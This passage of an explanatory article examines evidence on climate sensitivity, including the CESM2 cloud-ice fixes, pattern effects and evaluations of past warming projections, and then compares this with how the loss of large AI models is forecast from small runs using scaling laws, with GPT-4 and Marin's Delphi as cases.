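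In 2022 Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues tested which part of the new atmosphere was responsible. In *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2*, they put the old cloud schemes back one at a time without retuning anything else. To save computing time, they used a coarser grid and compared the cooling after 100 model years, when some versions were still getting colder. They estimated each version's sensitivity with a simplified ocean, which gives a higher figure for CESM2 than the usual 5.3°C.

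| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling after 100 years | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 9.0°C | 6.1°C |
| Old atmosphere throughout | 6.3°C | 3.7°C |
| Old turbulence scheme only | 8.9°C | 6.2°C |
| Old cloud microphysics only | 6.3°C | 4.3°C |
| Old ice-formation scheme only | 5.9°C | 3.8°C |
| New schemes, ice limit removed | 6.9°C | 5.0°C |
| New schemes, ice limit removed and shorter time step | 6.4°C | 4.0°C |

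The excess came from the microphysics (the formulas for how droplets and ice crystals form, grow and fall) and from the scheme for how ice crystals first appear. The turbulence scheme made almost no difference.

Zhu's team looked for errors in the new schemes rather than return to the old ones, because the new ones had a firmer basis in theory. The code limited the number of ice particles in a cloud by adding up the sources of ice crystals. When developers introduced the new ice-formation scheme, they did not update the limit to include the crystals it produced. The scheme could therefore add ice mass to a cloud but not more particles, so the particles grew artificially large and fell out too quickly. This left the clouds with too little ice, and so too little of the offset that ice provides.

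Removing the limit eliminated most of the excess cooling, but in some places it produced about ten times as many ice particles as researchers have observed. The team then shortened the microphysics time step from 600 seconds to 75, which reduced the number of particles to a realistic level. Shortening it further made little difference.

These two changes and some minor tuning lowered the model's sensitivity from 5.3°C to 3.9°C, as measured by the same method. In a 500-year ice-age run, the planet cooled by 6.7°C and was heading for about 7.3°C of cooling, slightly more than the proxy range. The team left out changes in vegetation because they doubted that the vegetation model worked in such cold air with so little carbon dioxide. In a trial, those changes added more than 1°C of cooling. If that extra cooling is real, the corrected model is still too sensitive to ice-age conditions.

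Both the original and the corrected model reproduce the warming between 1850 and 2014. The original warms more in response to greenhouse gases, but its clouds also respond more strongly to aerosols, with a forcing of −1.7 watts per square metre instead of −1.3. These two errors roughly cancel over the historical period. The models also respond almost identically at first to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Sensitivity estimates based on only the first 20 years are 3.4°C for the original and 3.2°C for the corrected version. The thermometer record therefore could not have shown which model was better, but their simulations of the ice age differ by several degrees.

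### Why the ice age can't test the corrected model

CESM2's developers did not use the ice age to build the model, so simulating it was an out-of-sample test. The same simulation is not an out-of-sample test for the corrected version, which Zhu's team chose partly because its simulated ice age looked acceptable.

The team can reasonably defend both changes. The outdated limit was an error regardless of its effect on the simulated ice age, and a shorter time step solves the same equations more accurately. The corrected model also matches satellite observations of clouds about as well as the original, better in some respects and worse in others. But the team looked for errors because the model was too cold, and stopped when it was roughly right. They had much less reason to look for errors that made it too warm, so the good match to the ice age may partly result from when they stopped looking.

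A new test requires a different climate, and Zhu has since run the corrected model on the Eocene. This test is only partly new, because the team already knew that the original model had made the Eocene too warm and that a less sensitive version would probably do better. Only a few past climates are well documented, and each becomes less useful as a test once modellers have used it to choose between versions.

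### From the ice age to a doubling of carbon dioxide

Researchers can also estimate sensitivity from the energy balance of the ice age, without using a climate model to reproduce its temperature. They first have to decide what counts as a forcing. Ice sheets grow and shrink over thousands of years in response to temperature, so they are a slow feedback, which the usual definition of ECS excludes. The standard solution, described by Zhu and Poulsen (2021) in *Last Glacial Maximum (LGM) climate forcing and ocean dynamical feedback*, is to treat slow feedbacks as forcings and account for their effects separately.

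*Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2024) takes its forcings from an earlier assessment. Ice sheets and lower sea level contribute −3.2 watts per square metre, vegetation −1.1, dust −1.0, methane and nitrous oxide about −0.85, and reduced carbon dioxide about −2.3, for a total of roughly −8.5. If the planet cooled by 6°C in response, each degree of cooling reduced the heat lost to space by 8.5 ÷ 6, or about 1.4, watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, so the implied sensitivity is 4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.8°C.

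This simple estimate is very uncertain because the forcings other than carbon dioxide have a standard deviation of 2 watts per square metre, and the cooling has a standard deviation of 1°C. A total forcing of 6.5 watts and a cooling of 7°C would give a sensitivity of 4.3°C, while 10.5 watts and 5°C would give 1.9°C.

The calculation also assumes that feedbacks are equally strong in cold and warm worlds. Friedrich and colleagues (2016) reconstructed 784,000 years of temperatures and found that the climate was considerably more sensitive in warm periods than in cold ones. If so, an estimate based on the ice age understates future warming. The earlier assessment corrected for this by about 0.3 watts per degree, which would raise the simple estimate from 2.8°C to about 3.6°C.

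Cooper and colleagues argue that a different correction matters more and works in the opposite direction. Feedbacks depend on where the temperature changes as well as by how much, and scientists call the dependence on location the pattern effect. Over the warm western Pacific, rising air carries heat high into the atmosphere, where it escapes easily to space, so a temperature change there produces a strong stabilizing response. In regions with bright low clouds, cooling the sea tends to produce more cloud, which reflects sunlight and cools the planet further.

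During the ice age, the ice sheets of North America strongly cooled the North Pacific and North Atlantic, where low clouds amplified the cooling. Carbon dioxide acts much more evenly across the globe, and North America has no such ice sheet today. The team measured the difference by giving five atmosphere models the sea-surface temperatures of the ice age, then those expected after a doubling of carbon dioxide, and comparing the energy flows. They also tried four reconstructions of the ice-age ocean. All five models were more sensitive to the ice-age pattern, and the team estimated the difference at 0.37 watts per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

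In the simple calculation, this correction lowers the sensitivity from 2.8°C to about 2.2°C. The full statistical analysis gives 2.4°C from the ice age alone, with a 90% range of 1.4°C to 5.0°C. Adding the historical record, studies of individual feedbacks and an older warm period gives an estimate of 2.9°C, with a range of 2.1°C to 4.1°C. The IPCC's range is 2°C to 5°C, so the ice age mainly helps rule out the highest values.

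The thermometer record is much weaker evidence about the upper end of climate sensitivity because it has a pattern effect of its own. Over the past century the western Pacific has warmed more than the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, which has strengthened the stabilizing feedbacks. Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues argue in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming* (2024) that this pattern has biased estimates of sensitivity based on observed warming. Scientists expect the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean to catch up eventually, so a highly sensitive planet could have warmed only modestly so far.

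### A warmer past and a large correction

Most of the evidence so far comes from colder periods, but a newer study covers a warm one, the middle of the Pliocene, about 3 million years ago. At that time, the air contained roughly as much carbon dioxide as it does today. Researchers used to think the planet was then about 3°C warmer than before industrialization, but recent reconstructions put the figure at about 4°C. One of these reconstructions implies a climate sensitivity of 4.8°C, as does a separate analysis of recent, lower estimates of ice age temperatures.

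Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, find that the pattern effect removes most of this increase. In the Pliocene, smaller ice sheets and different vegetation and coastlines warmed the Southern Ocean and North Atlantic especially strongly, and low cloud cover there shrank, which amplified the warming. After correcting the Pliocene and ice-age evidence for this effect and combining it with the other evidence, they estimate a sensitivity of 2.8°C, with a 90% range of 2.1°C to 4.0°C.

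Much of the reduction therefore depends on a correction that nobody can observe directly. The researchers calculate it with five atmosphere models. Clouds are the least certain part of these models, and one of the five is the CESM2 atmosphere that Zhu's team found to be faulty. For the Pliocene, the correction's standard deviation is almost as large as the correction. The direction of the correction is more certain, because all five models agree on it for both periods and the reason for it is well understood. The main weakness is the Southern Ocean, where there are few proxies, because the Pliocene correction depends heavily on how much that ocean warmed.

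The lower estimate also applies only while today's ice sheets remain largely intact. Cooper and colleagues warn that if the West Antarctic ice sheet were lost, the pattern of warming could shift and bring back some of the feedbacks that amplified warming in the Pliocene.

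## How well have projections of global warming come out?

Scientists have been publishing projections of global warming since 1970, so many are now old enough to check. Unlike simulations of the ice age, these projections were published before anyone knew the result, so nobody could have tuned them to match it.

In 2020, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues checked 17 of these projections in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They searched for papers that projected both global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and found 14 projections in 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993. They added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports, the last from 2001. They compared each projection with five records of global temperature, from its year of publication until 2017 or the end of the projection.

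A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail this test even if its climate model is sound, because people may cause more or less forcing than the modellers assumed. Hausfather's team therefore ran a second test that corrects for errors in the assumed forcing.

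### Removing the error in forcing

For each projection, and for the real planet, they calculated an implied transient climate response (TCR):

implied TCR = F2x × ΔT ÷ ΔF

ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing over the same years. F2x is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. The formula multiplies the warming per unit of forcing by F2x to give the warming for a doubling. They left out volcanic forcing because the temperature has too little time to respond to it.

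The best-known projections in the study come from a 1988 paper by James Hansen's group, which described three scenarios. Greenhouse gases grew very quickly in Scenario A, while drastic cuts in Scenario C kept the forcing roughly constant after 2000. Scenario B lay between them, and the group called it perhaps the most plausible. By 2017, it had overestimated the warming since publication by about 54%.

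The scenario's forcing had also grown 27% faster than the real forcing. Hansen's group designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy ozone and also trap heat. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the overestimate of CFCs was almost as large as the scenario's total excess forcing.

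To illustrate the correction, suppose in round figures that the real forcing grew by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade and the planet warmed by 0.18°C per decade. The implied TCR is then 3.7 × 0.18 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.7°C. In Scenario B, the forcing grew by 0.51 watts per decade (27% faster) and the temperature rose by 0.28°C, which implies a TCR of 3.7 × 0.28 ÷ 0.51, or about 2.0°C. The forecast warming was therefore 54% too fast, but the model's response to each watt was only about a fifth too strong.

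That remaining error falls within the uncertainty about the real forcing, so Scenario B passed the second test. Hansen's model may still have been somewhat too sensitive. Its ECS was 4.2°C, and RealClimate estimates that a model with a sensitivity of about 3.6°C would have matched the observations better.

After the correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. One of the other three, a 1971 projection by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, showed far too little warming because their calculation omitted some of the ways in which carbon dioxide and water vapour affect the energy balance (Gavin, 2019, *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*). Schneider and a colleague published a new projection in 1981, which was consistent with observations.

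Scenario C failed for a different reason. It projected too little warming, but its implied TCR was too high. The simulated planet kept warming after 2000 because its ocean was still responding to earlier forcing, while the forcing hardly changed. Dividing that warming by a very small change in forcing exaggerates the TCR. All three scenarios came from one model and should have given similar TCRs, so the correction is reliable only when forcing grows fairly steadily.

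### Better than forecasting no change?

Hausfather's team also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of a forecast that the temperature would not change. In essence, for a warming trend:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of the no-change forecast)

A perfect projection scores 1, and one less accurate than the no-change forecast scores below 0. The no-change forecast misses all of the observed warming, so a projection that is 54% too high scores about 0.46. Scenario B's published score is 0.48, which is the median after allowing for uncertainty in the observations.

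The table compares Hansen's scenarios with the IPCC's 1990 projection and with calculations by J. M. Mitchell in 1970 and J. S. Sawyer in 1972.

| Projection | Skill for warming over time | Skill for implied TCR |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
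| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The average score across all the projections was 0.69 on both measures. Correcting for forcing improved some projections' scores but worsened others, including that of Mitchell's, which had forecast the temperature very well because two errors cancelled. Several models of the 1970s assumed that the planet reaches equilibrium immediately, with no delay from the ocean, so they projected too much warming per watt of forcing. They also ignored every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so they underestimated the forcing. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the study, considers even Sawyer's success partly lucky.

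Assuming no change in temperature was a reasonable benchmark for the early projections. Skeptical Science's *How well have climate models projected global warming?* recounts that scientists widely thought the Earth was cooling when the geochemist Wallace Broecker forecast a pronounced warming in 1975. By 2001, that benchmark was much easier to beat, because a forecaster could extend the recent warming trend.

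The 17 projections are also not independent tests, because three came from one paper and all were compared with the same planet's temperatures over overlapping years. If natural variability had made those decades unusually warm or cool, most of the projections would have looked more accurate or less accurate together.

The economist McKitrick (2020), a critic of mainstream climate projections, argues that the records are too short to determine TCR. Pinatubo cooled the planet near the start of the period, which made the later warming look steeper. When he removed the effects of volcanoes and El Niño, the observed trend since 1988 fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade, well below Scenario B's 0.28. He also argues that the team's statistical method exaggerates its precision. His alternative, which compares year-to-year changes, gives ranges so wide that they include a TCR of zero. But he concedes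 that this method discards much of the information in the data, so the ranges are wide partly because of the method he chose. He is right that the test was easy for some projections to pass. For example, the skill score for the implied TCR of the IPCC's 2001 projection could lie anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98.

Global average temperature is also easier to project than most features of the climate. Averaging over the whole planet removes most of the weather, and steadily rising greenhouse gases have dominated the trend. In the 1970s, models without winds or ocean currents could forecast it. Sea ice has been harder. According to RealClimate's *Model-Obs Comparisons*, earlier generations of climate models made Arctic sea ice much too stable, while recent ones get its decline about right. Even dividing the globe into land and sea reveals a discrepancy. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators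 of Global Climate Change 2025*, report that land has warmed about 1.75 times as much as the ocean, while the latest models project a ratio of 1.4 to 1.7 by the end of the century.

### The record since 2017

The planet has since warmed quickly. It was about 1.51°C warmer in 2024 than in the late nineteenth century. The figure fell to 1.39°C in 2025, still higher than in any year before 2023. Forster and colleagues estimate that natural influences, such as El Niño, added about 0.15°C in 2024 and very little in 2025. The decade from 2016 to 2025 was 0.32°C warmer than the decade before it. In 2021 the IPCC had projected 0.16 to 0.36°C per decade for a middle emissions scenario, so the observed rate is within that range, near the top.

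The new data have also brought observations closer to Hansen's Scenario B. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* puts the observed trend from 1984 to 2025 at 0.23°C per decade, against 0.29 in Scenario B. The blog had earlier calculated 0.19 for the years up to 2017. The closer match doesn't necessarily vindicate the 1988 model, because Scenario B still assumes more CFCs and methane than the atmosphere actually contains.

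Modelling centres around the world run the same scenarios and pool the results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 analysis by Zeke Hausfather, compares three generations of these models with the temperature record. The last row of the table includes only the newest-generation models whose TCR falls within the IPCC's likely range.

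| Generation | Average warming since 1970 | Observed warming in recent years |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP3, about 2004 | Almost the same as observed | Faster than nearly all the models |
| CMIP5, about 2011 | About 10% too fast | Faster than nearly all the models |
| CMIP6, about 2020 | About 23% too fast | Slightly faster than the average model |
| CMIP6, likely TCR only | Similar to CMIP5 | Within the range of the models |

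The older models therefore did better over 55 years, and the newest ones over the last two decades. Between 2011 and 2025 the planet warmed at about 0.4°C per decade, but that period began with a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and ended soon after an El Niño. Forster and colleagues estimate the human-caused rate at 0.27°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. Hausfather thinks it is too early to say how much of the recent acceleration will last. From 1998 to 2012 the planet seemed to warm more slowly than the models projected, and much of that gap later disappeared. The planet is now warming faster than the CMIP5 models projected, and this gap is larger than the earlier one.

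### The over-sensitive models

On average, CMIP6 models have warmed too fast since 1970 because some of them are very sensitive. One of these was CESM2, which represented cloud ice incorrectly. The equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of CMIP6 models ranges from 1.9°C to 5.6°C, and a simple average weights every model equally, however implausible its sensitivity.

In its 2007 report, the IPCC based its projections on the average and spread of the models. In 2021 it combined the simulations with observed warming and its own estimates of ECS and TCR, which also drew on past climates and studies of individual feedbacks. The resulting projections were close to those of the CMIP5 models. Hausfather and others later proposed a simpler method that gives nearly the same result: keep only models with a TCR between 1.4°C and 2.2°C. On average, the full set of CMIP6 models passes 1.5°C of warming around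 2025, and the selected models around 2030. Forster and colleagues also expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030, based on its current level and rate.

This selection makes forecasts more credible, but scientists estimated the likely range of TCR partly from observed warming. The selected models' good match to past temperatures is therefore not an out-of-sample test, and neither is the corrected CESM2's match to the ice age.

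### A growing energy imbalance

The evidence includes the Earth's energy imbalance as well as its surface temperature. This imbalance, the gap between the energy the planet absorbs and emits, has grown from about 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 to 1.04 in 2006–2025, according to Forster and colleagues.

The imbalance depends on sensitivity because it equals the forcing minus the extra heat that the warmer planet already gives off. Suppose the forcing is 3 watts and the planet has warmed by 1.3°C. If each degree of warming sends an extra 2 watts to space, the planet gives off an extra 2.6 watts, the imbalance is 0.4 watts, and the ECS is about 2°C. If each degree sends only 1.3 watts, the imbalance is 1.3 watts and the ECS is about 3°C. A larger imbalance therefore suggests a more sensitive planet, provided that scientists have the forcing right.

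Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) found in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* that a model's equilibrium climate sensitivity is hard to infer from its trend in total imbalance, but easier to infer from its separate trends in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat. Since 2001 satellites have measured a strong rise in absorbed sunlight, partly offset by a strong rise in emitted heat. Models with low sensitivity show only weak trends in both. Every model with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or less fell outside the range of the satellite measurements. A sensitivity of 2.5°C would fit the measurements only if scientists had underestimated the recent decline in aerosol cooling by at least half.

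This result suggests a higher sensitivity than the 2.8°C estimated from past climates, although the 90% range of that estimate extends to 4.0°C. One weakness of the result is that absorbed sunlight has risen more per degree of warming in the satellite data than in any CMIP6 model. If all the models are missing something, the ones that come closest to the data may not have the right sensitivity. In Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*, the climate scientist Seiji Yukimoto suggests that models may misrepresent how clouds respond to changes in aerosols.

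Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, compared 30 models with the observed size of the imbalance as well as its trend. Thirteen matched the average size from 2001 to 2025, and this comparison favoured sensitivities between 3°C and 5°C. Only 10 matched the trend. The simulated imbalance tended to be too large early in the period and too small later, so part of the agreement on average size came from cancelling errors. Bimpiri and colleagues think this pattern points to natural variability or incorrect forcing rather than to models being too insensitive. The Pacific was in an unusual state in the early 2000s, with more low cloud in the east reflecting sunlight, and aerosol cooling has since declined faster than the models assumed.

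### Four decades of estimating sensitivity

Most of the projections from the 1970s used sensitivities between 2.0°C and 2.4°C. In 1979 a panel led by the American meteorologist Jule Charney estimated a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Four years later, another US National Academy report described the lower half of that range as more probable. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

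Charney's range was 3 degrees wide. After 42 years of satellites, faster computers and further warming, the IPCC's likely range was 1.5 degrees wide, and its very likely range was still 3 degrees wide.

More years of data improve some measurements. RealClimate noted in 2018 that ten more years had halved the uncertainty in the warming trend since 1984. But the forcing remains much less certain than the temperature. Forster and colleagues estimate that by 2025 greenhouse gases and ozone had added about 4.1 watts per square metre, while aerosols had removed between 0.4 and 1.6. Even if the first figure were exact, the total could range from about 2.5 to 3.7 watts per square metre. The same observed warming would imply a response per watt almost 50% stronger at the low end than at the high end.

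## How is a large AI model forecast from small ones, and how close have the forecasts come?

Climate scientists remain unsure about climate sensitivity partly because they cannot measure the forcing precisely. In an AI forecast, the equivalent of forcing is training compute, which developers know almost exactly because they choose the size of the model and the amount of training text. They are uncertain about how far the loss will fall in response.

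### From a recipe to a curve

The developer first fixes a recipe, which consists of a model design, a mixture of training text and rules for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that control training. The recipe uses rules rather than fixed values because the best settings change with scale. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives an example from Marin, an open project whose members publish their code, data and training records as they work. Marin's formula lowers the learning rate when a model is wider or trains on more text. If the batch size (the amount of text in each training step) stays the same, training on ten times as much text lowers the rate by about 55%, and doubling the model's width lowers it by about 20%.

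Developers therefore extrapolate the learning rate as well as the loss. If the extrapolated learning rate is poor, the large model will perform worse than forecast from the small runs. Lourie and colleagues tried to predict the loss of larger models at every combination of settings, but none of their formulas was as accurate as a scaling law that predicted the loss only at the best settings.

Next, the developer picks several compute budgets and looks for the model size that gives the lowest loss on each. On the same budget, a larger model has to train on less text. With 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, for example, a developer can train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 36 billion tokens, or one with 6.7 billion parameters on about 7 billion tokens. A model that is too small cannot capture many of the patterns in its text, while one that is too large trains on too little text to make good use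 of its parameters. A plot of loss against model size for one budget is therefore a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point marks the best size.

Researchers call these curves IsoFLOP profiles, because every model on a curve uses the same number of FLOPs. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, lists them as one of three methods in an influential 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, which introduced the Chinchilla model. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) applied them to 255 models, 85 trained on each of three collections of text.

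All the models on a curve use the same compute, so differences in their loss reflect only how that compute is split between model size and training text. A developer that skipped this step might balance its smallest models badly and its larger ones well, and then mistake the benefit of better balance for a benefit of more compute.

The best model at each budget supplies one point, a level of compute and the loss it achieved. The developer then fits a scaling law to these points:

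L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

Here E is the loss floor, and a computer searches for the values of E, A and α that bring the curve closest to the points. If the law holds, the excess loss (the loss minus the floor) falls along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes several checks on the fit. Developers can leave the largest of the small runs out of the fit and see whether the curve predicts them, or repeat runs with different random seeds. They can also look for a trend in the errors, which would suggest that the slope or the floor is changing.

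The developer forecasts the large model's loss by putting the planned run's compute into the formula. It then trains the model by the same recipe and compares the actual loss with the forecast.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has fitted this curve, where C0 is the compute of the largest run in the fit:

L = 1.8 + 0.6 · (C/C0)^(−0.15)

| Compute relative to C0 | Loss | Excess above the floor |
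|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| 333 | 2.05 | 0.25 |

These losses are in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. A loss of 2.40 means the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 9%, and a loss of 2.05 means about 13%. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining excess, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

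Suppose the developer trains a model with 333 times the compute of C0, and its loss differs from the forecast by 0.2%, or about 0.004. Most of the loss is the floor, so the error is a larger share of the excess, about 1.6%. Since the curve is nearly flat at this point, lowering the loss by 0.004 would take about 11% more compute, which would add about $11 million to the cost of a $100 million run.

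The error is also small compared with the improvement. A forecast of no change from C0 would have been wrong by 0.35, and the scaling law's error is about 99% smaller. On the skill score that Hausfather's team used for climate projections, the scaling law would get 0.99, while the 17 projections averaged 0.69. But no change is a weak baseline, because no developer would pay for a run 333 times larger without expecting some improvement. A more sensible baseline assumes that every further tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.25, as the last one did. It predicts a loss of 1.78, which is below the floor and wrong by almost 0.28. The scaling law's error is more than 98% smaller than that too.

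A small mistake in the exponent can easily produce an error larger than 0.2%. If the developer had estimated α as 0.14 instead of 0.15, with the other numbers unchanged, the forecast would have been 0.015 too high, nearly four times the error in the example. Zhao and Ren explain that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the developer extrapolates, and that not knowing the floor exactly adds further uncertainty.

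Lourie and colleagues work out how an error in one small run affects the forecast. The effect depends on how far that run lies from the middle of the ladder and how far the developer extrapolates. Suppose a developer knows the floor and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the excess loss at five budgets, spaced evenly over a hundredfold range of compute. If the excess at the largest budget is 1% too high, the forecast excess at 333 times that budget will be about 1.6% too high. The same error at the middle budget raises the forecast by only 0.2%, and at the smallest budget it lowers the forecast by about 1.2%. Developers therefore have to tune the models at both ends of the ladder especially carefully. For instance, a poor learning rate in the smallest models makes the curve look steeper than it is and the forecast too optimistic.

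### GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is OpenAI's for GPT-4. Trying many settings on the full-size model was impractical, so the company developed training methods meant to behave predictably at every scale. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents the forecast of the model's final loss as a test of those methods.

OpenAI fitted the same formula in different letters, L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the floor and b is negative. It used smaller models trained by the same methods, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the extrapolation factor was at least 10,000, about thirty times larger than in the worked example. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any of its partial results.

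OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, a large body of text that was not in the training data. This avoided the common problem of a model scoring well on public text simply because it saw that text in training. OpenAI chose to forecast loss because loss tends to vary less erratically with compute than other measures do. It also forecast scores on a coding test.

OpenAI reported that the fitted law predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy". The evidence is a chart on which GPT-4 lies close to a dotted line fitted to the smaller models. OpenAI did not give a figure for the error, and the chart shows compute only relative to GPT-4's. The company also withheld the model's size, design, training compute, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the fit, try another formula or calculate how much extra compute would change the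 loss by as much as the error.

OpenAI also published its forecast of the loss only after it knew the result, so readers have to trust that the company made the forecast when it says it did, and that it did not make several and report the best. OpenAI hoped that developers would commonly register predictions before training large models. Hansen's group published its Pinatubo forecast in advance, so a failure would have been public.

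### Delphi

In 2026, Marin forecast large models from small ones with Delphi, a suite of models built for testing extrapolation. Marin's *About Delphi* describes three parts: a recipe that gives a model configuration for any compute budget, the models trained with that recipe, and a scaling law that predicts the larger models from the smaller ones.

The team trained 81 smaller models with budgets between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. One is the model mentioned above with 6.7 billion parameters and 7 billion tokens, which Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes. It was trained on only about one token per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest Delphi model. The team needs some lopsided models like this one because it can locate the bottom of each U-shaped curve only by training models on both sides of it.

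All the models share one basic design and were trained on the same mixture of web pages, computer code and mathematical text. Marin also tried to reduce the number of settings that change with scale. Its optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, keeps the overall size of each main block of parameters constant. This makes weight decay unnecessary, so the team did not have to work out how much a larger model needs. The learning rate still has to change. One part of Marin's rule multiplies it by (T0/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T0 is 2.5 billion. This factor is about 0.74 for 7 billion tokens and about 0.19 for the 628 billion tokens of the largest run.

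The team then published a forecast of the final loss for a model with 25 billion parameters and a budget of 10^23 FLOPs, 333 times the largest budget in the fit. When Marin trained the model, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. The team also used a separate method to forecast benchmark scores from the suite.

This is much better evidence than the GPT-4 forecast. The team published its prediction in advance, stated the error and released the models, so other researchers can check the result and try different methods on the same data. But the evidence comes from a smaller scale, since training Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as much compute as training the largest Delphi model.

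Marin says it made the forecast with 300 times less compute than the large run. That figure fits the largest of the 81 small runs, but together they used more. If only ten of them had used the top budget, those ten would have used about 3% of the large run's compute. The project also ran 3,737 trials of different hyperparameters, covering 24 combinations of model width, batch size and amount of text. The forecast's accuracy therefore depended on thousands of experiments as well as on a formula with three fitted numbers.

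### A second look at the same runs

Because the Delphi records are public, other researchers could test how much the forecast depended on the method. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, used the 81 small runs to predict the loss of seven larger ones on Paloma, a collection of test texts from many sources. The larger runs were three at 10^21 FLOPs, three at 10^22 and the single run at 10^23. Within each group of three, the runs differed only in random seed.

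One of Li and Liu's methods was a plain fit of the formula from the Chinchilla paper. Another used TabPFN, a general-purpose model that other researchers had trained to find patterns in tables of numbers. TabPFN predicted how far the larger runs would depart from the plain fit, based on how far each small run had departed from it.

| Method | Average error on the seven larger runs |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, correcting the plain fit | 0.009 |
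| Marin's own forecast | 0.018 |
| TabPFN, predicting the loss directly | 0.053 |
| Plain fit | 0.149 |

The plain fit's average error was eight times that of Marin's forecast. In the worked example, a loss forecast that was 0.149 too high would miss over 40% of the improvement. To lower the loss by 0.149 at the end of the curve, the developer would need more than twenty times the compute.

Li and Liu do not explain why the plain fit did so badly. The small runs clearly contained enough information, since two other methods extracted much better forecasts from them. The likeliest explanation is that the plain fit had a harder job. Its formula is

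L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. It has five numbers to fit instead of three, and it has to describe every combination of size and data, including the lopsided ones. It also assumes that a shortage of parameters adds the same amount to the loss however much text the model sees. If that is only roughly true, the fitting program compensates by shifting the floor and the exponents. The shifts may hardly matter among the small runs, but they can matter a great deal at 333 times the compute.

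Marin's recipe assigns one configuration to each budget, so the team needed to know only how loss falls with compute among well-balanced models. *Skaling* (2026) provides evidence that this is an easier problem. It fitted several formulas to the lower-compute runs in another suite, Farseer, and used them to predict 112 higher-compute runs. The plain formula did worst near the best balance of size and data, where developers most want to forecast, with an average error of 3.47%. In that region, a separate power law for each fixed ratio of tokens to parameters had an error of only 0.77%, and a single formula in which the effects of size and data depend on each other had an error of 0.88%.

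The fitting program may have contributed too. In the standard procedure, it starts from 4,500 combinations of initial values and keeps the best result. But *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that very different curves can match the same small runs almost equally well.

Judging by the reanalysis, Marin's 0.2% error on its largest run was probably partly luck. If that run's loss was around 2.3, the error was about 0.005. But Marin's average error over all seven runs was 0.018, so if Li and Liu scored the same forecast, the error on the other six must have averaged about 0.02. Those six runs were smaller and closer to the fitted range, so they should have been easier to predict. An error of a little under 1% may therefore be a fairer measure of the method's accuracy.

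TabPFN has the lowest average error in the table, but this does not show that it is the best way to forecast a large run. Its error was about 0.005 at 10^21 FLOPs, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 on the largest run, at 10^23, where Marin's forecast was several times closer. Li and Liu also made their predictions after the results were public. They withheld those results from TabPFN, but researchers working with finished runs can try several methods and report whichever works best. Marin could not do this because it had already published its forecast.

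### New recipes, new forecasts

A scaling law applies to one recipe, and Marin soon changed recipes. Its next large model was a mixture of experts, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The model had 129 billion parameters but used only 16 billion for any one token. Marin gave it the same budget as the largest Delphi run, 10^23 FLOPs, and again published a forecast before training. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the final loss was within 1% of the forecast.

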